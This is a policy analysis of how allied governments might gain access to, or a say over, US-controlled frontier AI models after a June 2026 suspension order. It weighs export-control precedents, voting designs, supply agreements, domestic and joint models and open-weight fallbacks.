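Cold War export controls come closer to a shared decision. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated what they sold to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. CoCom had no treaty, and members enforced its lists of controlled items through their own laws. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet Union generally needed the consent of all the others.

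CoCom shows that governments will accept a veto over security matters if they share an enemy and one member has enough influence. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States used its veto to block nearly all exceptions for sales to the Soviet Union for about nine years. European exporters suspected that Washington was also protecting American firms.

Enforcement was uneven because each country enforced the rules itself. In the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian company Kongsberg secretly supplied the Soviet Union with equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. The countries had agreed unanimously to restrict such exports, but that did not prevent a company from lying on its licence application.

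CoCom's veto could block sales but gave no one a right to buy. A similar veto over AI releases would let Japan block an American company from offering a model to a third country, but would not let Japan stop the US government from suspending one. Neither the Soviet Union nor any other buyer had a vote in CoCom, so it is a poor template for giving a say to people who depend on a supplier.

CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, dropped the veto over sales. Its 42 members set lists of weapons and sensitive technology by consensus, but each decides alone whether to license a particular export. If one member approves a sensitive sale that another refused within the past three years, it must tell the rest, normally within 30 days and at most 60. For example, if the United States refused to let a bank use an American model and France then licensed a similar French one, France would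 report the approval after granting it.

Members give up very little sovereignty this way, which helps to explain why so many joined. But changes to the lists require consensus, and Russia is a member. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, several other members, including the United States, Britain and the Netherlands, have introduced similar national controls on advanced chips and quantum computers without waiting for agreement at Wassenaar. A body that includes rivals may be unable to update its rules when the technology is changing fastest.

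### Security, speed and self-interest

The main objection to the stronger designs is that no government will let other countries decide about its security. Belfield expects Washington to keep the final say, and Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty has no political support for now. An American president who left a dangerous model running because Canada and Italy had outvoted the United States would struggle to justify it after an attack.

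The best reply is to let the home government act alone in an emergency and share with its partners only the decision to extend the emergency measure. American officials could suspend a model for a fixed number of days, and a longer suspension would need approval from a majority of the partner group. Europe's response to the 737 MAX offers some support for this. EU countries share an aviation safety agency, but several grounded the aircraft on their own before the agency acted for all of them.

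The length of the emergency period can determine whether the partners vote before a suspension ends. If it had been 30 days in June, Fable 5 would have been back long before any vote. With a ten-day limit, the partners would have voted on 22 June, eight days before Commerce lifted the controls. The default when members cannot agree also matters. If a suspension ends unless a majority renews it, the home government has to persuade its partners. If a majority is needed to end it instead, the partners have to persuade each other, and a few absent members can keep the model off.

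A government could still avoid the limit by issuing a new order each time the old one expired. Members could require new evidence for a second order, but they could not force Washington to comply, only publicize its refusal.

Votes are also slow. This matters much less for releases, since a vote could take place within the 30 days that Rasser would allow for a review. For suspensions, the emergency power covers the first few days, and after that a handful of regulators who already know the model can usually vote within a week. Creating the group takes much longer, so a government can only use it in an emergency if it already exists.

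Members may also vote for commercial reasons, just as they might lobby for commercial reasons in a consultation. Under a veto, one self-interested member can decide the outcome. A majority vote is much harder for one member to sway. If one of the seven regulators always voted to stop, and the other six judged honestly and made mistakes independently, a majority would still stop only about 0.2% of safe models. If that one regulator instead always voted to let a model run, the group would still stop about 98% of dangerous ones.

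A majority vote gives less protection against countries that vote as a bloc. Four countries that had each invested heavily in domestic models could keep foreign ones out of use and describe the decision as caution. The safeguards against lobbying in a consultation would also help, but would not stop four governments that had already made a deal.

Finally, developers may move to a country outside the group. Belfield compares such places to tax havens and argues that members could refuse to sell them advanced chips. A developer that moved would fall behind, because companies need each new generation of chips to compete. Refusing to sell chips is a fairly strong response while frontier models need enormous data centres, but it becomes weaker as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year.

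Users can leave more easily than developers can. Rasser warns that each unpredictable interruption pushes customers towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as capable. If a group of allies voted to block a model and a Chinese company then published an equally dangerous one, the group would have protected nobody and lost some of its influence. Admitting China would solve that problem, but members could then share much less evidence. The allies could still vote on what their own companies release, and separately ask Beijing for a limited promise about the few open-weight models that would endanger both sides.

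## Seeking guaranteed access or domestic models instead of a say

Governments that objected to the June order mostly asked for access to the models to be restored. Few are known to have asked for a vote on future orders, and several promised to build or buy alternatives so they would depend less on Washington next time.

An exemption from the order would have given Britain access to Fable 5 but no say in the decision. British firms could have kept the model while it was offline elsewhere, but British officials would not have seen the evidence against it, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could have ended the exemption with another letter. If Washington had consulted Britain instead, British experts could have disputed the evidence, but British firms might have lost the model anyway. A government that mainly wants its hospitals to keep working may reasonably prefer the exemption. An exemption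 is worth less to a country that fears an attack, because a criminal elsewhere could use the model to look for flaws, just as the country's own network defenders could.

### Britain's request and the talks at Evian

Prime Minister Keir Starmer reportedly wanted an exemption for British nationals and companies. *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) reports that by 16 June an anonymous source had told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. An unnamed administration official called it "completely illogical" to exempt any country, even a G7 ally, according to the New York Post's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026).

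The official had a reasonable argument against exempting a whole country. If a bypass made Fable 5 dangerous, someone with a British account could have used that bypass as easily as anyone else. The argument is much weaker for named organisations. Ten days later, Lutnick let more than 100 vetted American organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, and he could have vetted a British bank in the same way.

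At the G7 summit in Evian the same week, leaders discussed a possible scheme to exempt a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban, according to three diplomatic sources in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). One source said several delegates had raised it with American officials, mainly Lutnick, around the opening dinner. Another said the partners could be countries or companies, so the idea was still vague, and a third expected no statement about it.

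The G7 summit produced no statement on access to AI models. The *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) has one paragraph on frontier models, which asks officials to discuss risks and share information but does not mention access or partners. The statement also calls on all countries to "avoid arbitrary export restrictions", but in a passage about energy. President Emmanuel Macron of France listed the summit's nine agreed texts in his closing remarks, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026), and none of the titles concerns access to models. Macron said the leaders had agreed to work on a platform where democracies could set common standards and share what they learned about security risks, and that ministers would meet in September to finalise it.

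Some later accounts describe the trusted-partner scheme as an American-led programme already under way. Bitter calls it a "reported initiative", which fits the summit documents better.

European leaders were also polite about the order while they sought access. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the technology lunch that it was in both sides' interest for Europeans to use the best models. She praised American moves to make AI firms act responsibly, according to techpartner.news. The National reports that diplomats called the conversations "delicate and evolving", and that the Europeans were expected to avoid the dispute between Washington and Anthropic. This was probably sensible diplomacy, but a government seeking access has a reason not to criticise how the other side reached its decision, which can make it harder to demand a say.

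### What became of the idea

Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, which removed the immediate need for an exemption. Officials had said that any relaxation would more likely apply worldwide than to particular allies, Koopman reported, and for Fable 5 it did. Access to the most capable models, which developers do not offer to the public, remained limited. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, and still could not use its successor, Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

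By September the White House had a "trusted partner" programme for companies, which lets members use the most advanced models before the public can. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes uncertainty about how a company qualifies. No country is publicly known to have joined. In October the administration had still not published its framework for frontier models, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

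Britain's experience in the autumn shows how little an ally can rely on informal access. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the White House justified its request to hold new models back from Britain's AI Security Institute by noting that OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies. By 11 October the administration had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain regained its access, but Washington made both decisions. In July, Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) had already called the American approach volatile.

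### Who chooses the partners

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos. A company has good reasons to want customers abroad, and at the start of July Anthropic was still planning to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Axios. But the first participants were all American, and Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* reports that foreign diplomats, who could appeal only to Anthropic, were complaining about this even before the June order.

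In July the administration took over more of the selection, according to two people familiar with the matter. They told CNBC that it was dictating which companies could use new frontier models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases. The change was probably smaller than it sounds, since officials had already approved a list of additional Glasswing members in the spring. Who chooses matters a good deal to a bank in Lisbon, because Anthropic would gain a customer by saying yes, whereas an American official would take a risk and gain very little.

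An earlier American scheme set different limits for different countries. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of advanced AI chips and of the weights of the most powerful closed models. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most countries, including India, Kenya, Poland and Portugal, could buy only limited numbers. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before most of its requirements took effect.

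Poland protested at being placed below Germany, which is a fair objection to sorting countries this way. But a Polish minister could read the rule and see which group Poland was in, and the Commerce Department accepted comments from anyone for about four months. By contrast, hardly anyone outside the administration knows how the 2026 programme selects its members.

Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts a further step, in which countries would get different versions of the same model. Japan and Britain might receive a strong version soon after launch, while other partners would get a weaker one with closer monitoring and shorter notice of withdrawal. Fighter aircraft are a rough precedent, since the United States has sometimes kept the best equipment for itself. But an aircraft stays much the same after delivery, whereas a provider can change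 a hosted model's abilities at any time. The article therefore calls for an agreement that specifies what determines allies' level of access, when Washington may restrict it, and what protects them from sudden withdrawal. In return, allies would accept common security standards and limits on sharing the technology with others.

### Negotiating the terms of supply

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that most countries should import frontier models and use their leverage to negotiate good terms. Leicht wants such trade to grow, having co-written a report on how the United States could export AI to its allies. Leicht reasons that weaker AI puts a country at a disadvantage, because its firms compete with better-equipped rivals and its defences face attackers with strong models. Leicht also claims that only the United States and China can afford to reach the frontier and stay there.

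Leicht recommends "compute for access" deals. A country offers sites, electricity and investment for data centres, and in return the developer promises the country's government a certain level of service. The agreement also includes guarantees for private firms there, which would otherwise depend on a developer's ordinary terms. OpenAI already makes deals with countries through its Stargate programme, but Leicht says most are too small to supply a whole economy.

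Leicht separates three risks because each needs a different remedy. A supplier might raise its prices, which a country can guard against by making it easy to switch models. A supplier might also run short of computing power and serve its home market first. Countries can't stockpile access to a hosted model like oil, so the best protection is to buy from several providers with data centres in several places. Finally, a supplier's government might cut the country off, and Leicht concedes that no contract fully prevents this. A country can keep some secure systems of its own, and a group of allies could keep a weaker developer such as France's Mistral in business as a shared fallback.

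The June order was a case of the third risk. Leicht calls a complete cut-off a nuclear option that would ruin the exporting country's credibility for a long time. Leicht may have been too optimistic about that deterrent, because the American government cut off two models for eighteen days and its allies responded partly by asking for more access. But the order wasn't a complete cut-off, since Anthropic's older models kept running. Cutting off every American model would do much more damage to both sides.

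Importers have some leverage. Washington runs a programme to promote AI exports, and American officials who want those exports have a reason to offer buyers some assurance. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, told Axios that the order made the administration's export strategy look irrelevant (Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Chicago Policy Review cites the Netherlands' ASML, Taiwan's chip factories and the Gulf states' money and energy as sources of leverage. It also warns that the more the United States needs a foreign supplier, the harder it will try to replace that supplier.

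Governments have not always used this leverage. In late June, while Mythos 5 was unavailable to them, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and minerals. They are not known to have obtained a promise of model access in return. They may have had other good reasons to join, but they gave up an obvious chance to ask for access.

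An agreement could include a say as well as guaranteed access. An importing government might accept a higher price for a clause that requires the American government to give it notice and hear its objections before any suspension. The American government would have to make that promise itself, because a developer cannot promise to disobey a government order.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways to respond to an organisation that serves people badly. They can leave ("exit") or complain from within ("voice"). A country that dislikes how Washington controls American models can move to other models or press to be heard.

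The possibility of leaving can make a complaint more effective, since a restaurant manager listens more closely to a diner who might not come back. Leaving can also weaken complaints. Hirschman's example was Nigeria's state railway, which ran badly despite competition from lorries. He suspected that the lorries had made the problem worse because the customers who would have complained most switched to them. The state would not let the railway fail, so it carried on with the customers who put up with bad service.

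Anthropic and OpenAI lose money when foreign customers leave, but the Commerce Department, like the railway, does not. The companies can lobby American officials on their customers' behalf, though they also have to stay on good terms with those officials. Exit is therefore likely to affect a company's prices and contracts more than a government's safety decisions.

Most politicians who reacted to the June order talked about relying less on foreign AI. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said a nation that depends on others for technology could be cut off overnight. In Britain, the former security minister Tom Tugendhat said national security was now more about "code than cannons" and criticised the government for putting safety rules before building capable AI. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports both remarks. Canada's Prime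 Minister, Mark Carney, thought nobody had done anything wrong so far, but said "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this" (Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026). He wanted to diversify, and later also campaigned for an international board to evaluate models. A country can pursue both, but its money and experts are limited.

### Domestic models in Europe and Britain

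The European Commission had proposed its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before the order. Nolan reports that one of its two main laws is meant to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, and the other would support chipmaking. The Commission estimates total investment at €422 billion, or about $490 billion, over a decade. It had not decided where the money would come from, and planned to consult member states and the European Investment Bank.

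Spread over ten years, that is about $49 billion a year for chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software together. American companies expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). Other large European totals include private money. The €200 billion for the InvestAI programme combines public and private investment, according to the Government of Canada's *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*.

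Critics also doubt that the package would create enough demand for European products. Only about 10% of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard, and foreign suppliers could compete for the rest. The economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble". The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) wants public bodies to favour European suppliers, because a developer without customers will not survive on grants. Leicht warns that if officials make hospitals and firms use a weaker model to protect a national champion, the country will be worse off every working day for the sake of guarding against a cut-off that may never happen.

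Britain's plans are smaller. The government had already announced a £500 million fund for British AI companies. Abecassis and colleagues projected that a single leading training run would cost about $1.1 billion in 2026, not including the purchase of the chips. The fund would cover little more than half of that. *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* (Saran, 2026) argues that Britain cannot rely on allies, and should fix its funding for start-ups and build more of the technology itself. That could reduce Britain's dependence in particular areas without giving it a frontier model.

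A newcomer has to pay for years of experiments as well as the training run, and by the time it catches up with this year's models, the leaders will have built better ones.

### A model built by several countries

Abecassis and colleagues propose that middle-sized economies build a frontier model together. Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so ten countries could split the cost of one model instead of each paying for its own. The countries would pool their data centres, research staff and specialised data. Abecassis and colleagues cite CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, suggested something similar after the June order, with the EU joining Australia, Britain, Canada and Singapore.

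The case for the proposal is strong on talent but weaker on computing power. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Many of those 87 live in California, though, and would need a good reason to move. In October 2025 the United States had about fourteen times as much AI computing power as the rest of the G7 combined. Abecassis and colleagues respond that the partnership could spend less by choosing its research directions well, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did. DeepSeek's models were comparable to the leading ones but still behind them.

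Of these alternatives, only a joint model would give its members a say as well as access, because they would govern it together and decide when to suspend it. But the members would then be home governments themselves. If Canada, France and Germany withdrew their model over a security flaw, a clinic in Nairobi that had switched to it to escape American decisions would lose its software again and would have no more say than before.

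### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is a country's most secure and cheapest protection against a sudden suspension, because no government can withdraw a downloaded copy.

However, these models trail the best closed ones. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues put the general lag at more than six months, though they noted that some open models nearly matched closed ones in certain capabilities, trailing by only three months. A lag of a few months is unlikely to matter much to a hospital that sorts scans or a firm that translates contracts, but it matters more to people defending a bank's network against attackers with newer tools. The gap is also wider for a country whose rivals can use models that developers withhold from the public.

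The larger risk is that developers stop releasing open models. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press developers to stop publishing weights once open models become dangerous enough. Leicht asks what would keep Chinese companies publishing their best work after other countries had come to depend on it. A government could go on using the last model it downloaded, but that model would slowly fall behind newer ones. Licences can also restrict use, as Meta's does by prohibiting most military uses of its Llama models.

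### Cost, time and what remains dependent

| Route | Main cost | How soon it could help | Who could still interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted-partner status | Political concessions | Within days of American approval | The US government |
| Supply agreement | Data centres, electricity and long contracts | Months to negotiate, longer to build | The US government, and the developer if the contract is weak |
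| Domestic frontier model | Billions for each generation | Years, if it succeeds | Governments that control chip supplies |
| Joint frontier model | The same bill, shared | Years | The members, and governments that control chip supplies |
| Open-weight model | Chips and electricity to run it | Now | Nobody for existing copies; developers can stop publishing new ones |

Every route in the table needs advanced chips, most of which American companies design. The Diffusion Rule was a plan to ration those chips by country. A government that builds its own models to escape American decisions would still need American permission to expand. This dependence is less urgent than relying on a hosted model, because installed chips keep working after an export ban, while access to a hosted model can end the same day. A country with a full data centre would have perhaps a few years to find another supplier.

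How much a country should spend on a fallback depends mainly on how long it expects a cut-off to last. In an invented example, a country would lose €100 million a day without American models and €30 million a day with a good fallback. If there is a 10% chance each year of an eighteen-day suspension like the one in June, the fallback saves an average of €126 million a year (0.1 × 18 × €70 million). That would easily justify keeping an open-weight model ready for €50 million a year, but not a domestic developer costing €1 billion. If the cut-off would instead last a whole year, with the same 10% chance, the saving would be about €2.6 billion, and the domestic developer would be worth its cost. People who cite the June suspension as a reason to build a frontier model are therefore relying on the risk of a much longer cut-off.

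A fallback also helps a government negotiate. If its hospitals can quickly switch to another model, even a somewhat worse one, a minister can refuse a bad offer. An expensive national project that never produces a usable model weakens the government's position. Leicht warns that a government that has already spent hundreds of millions will be tempted to wait another year for results, and will put off negotiating for imports in the meantime.

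### Countries with neither option

According to Brookings, some 46 countries were publicly funding about 135 AI projects of their own in 2026. Roughly three quarters of the world's countries had no such project, and a funded project is still far from a frontier model. Few countries without a project are likely to become trusted partners either, because they have no essential factory or large market to bargain with.

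These countries could lose influence if richer ones find a way to avoid the effects of such orders. In June, Britain, Canada and the EU complained about the order loudly enough for American officials to notice, and everyone else it had cut off benefited when the controls ended worldwide. If the next order exempts Britain and the EU, their ministers will have less reason to object. Kenya, like the customers left on Hirschman's railway, would then lose the benefit of their complaints.

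Open-weight models are the most realistic substitute for such countries. Several neighbours could share a data centre and the engineers to run it, which would cost far less than training a model. But a model does not protect a country whose old power system is vulnerable to attack unless the country also has people who can use it to find the flaws and the money to repair them.
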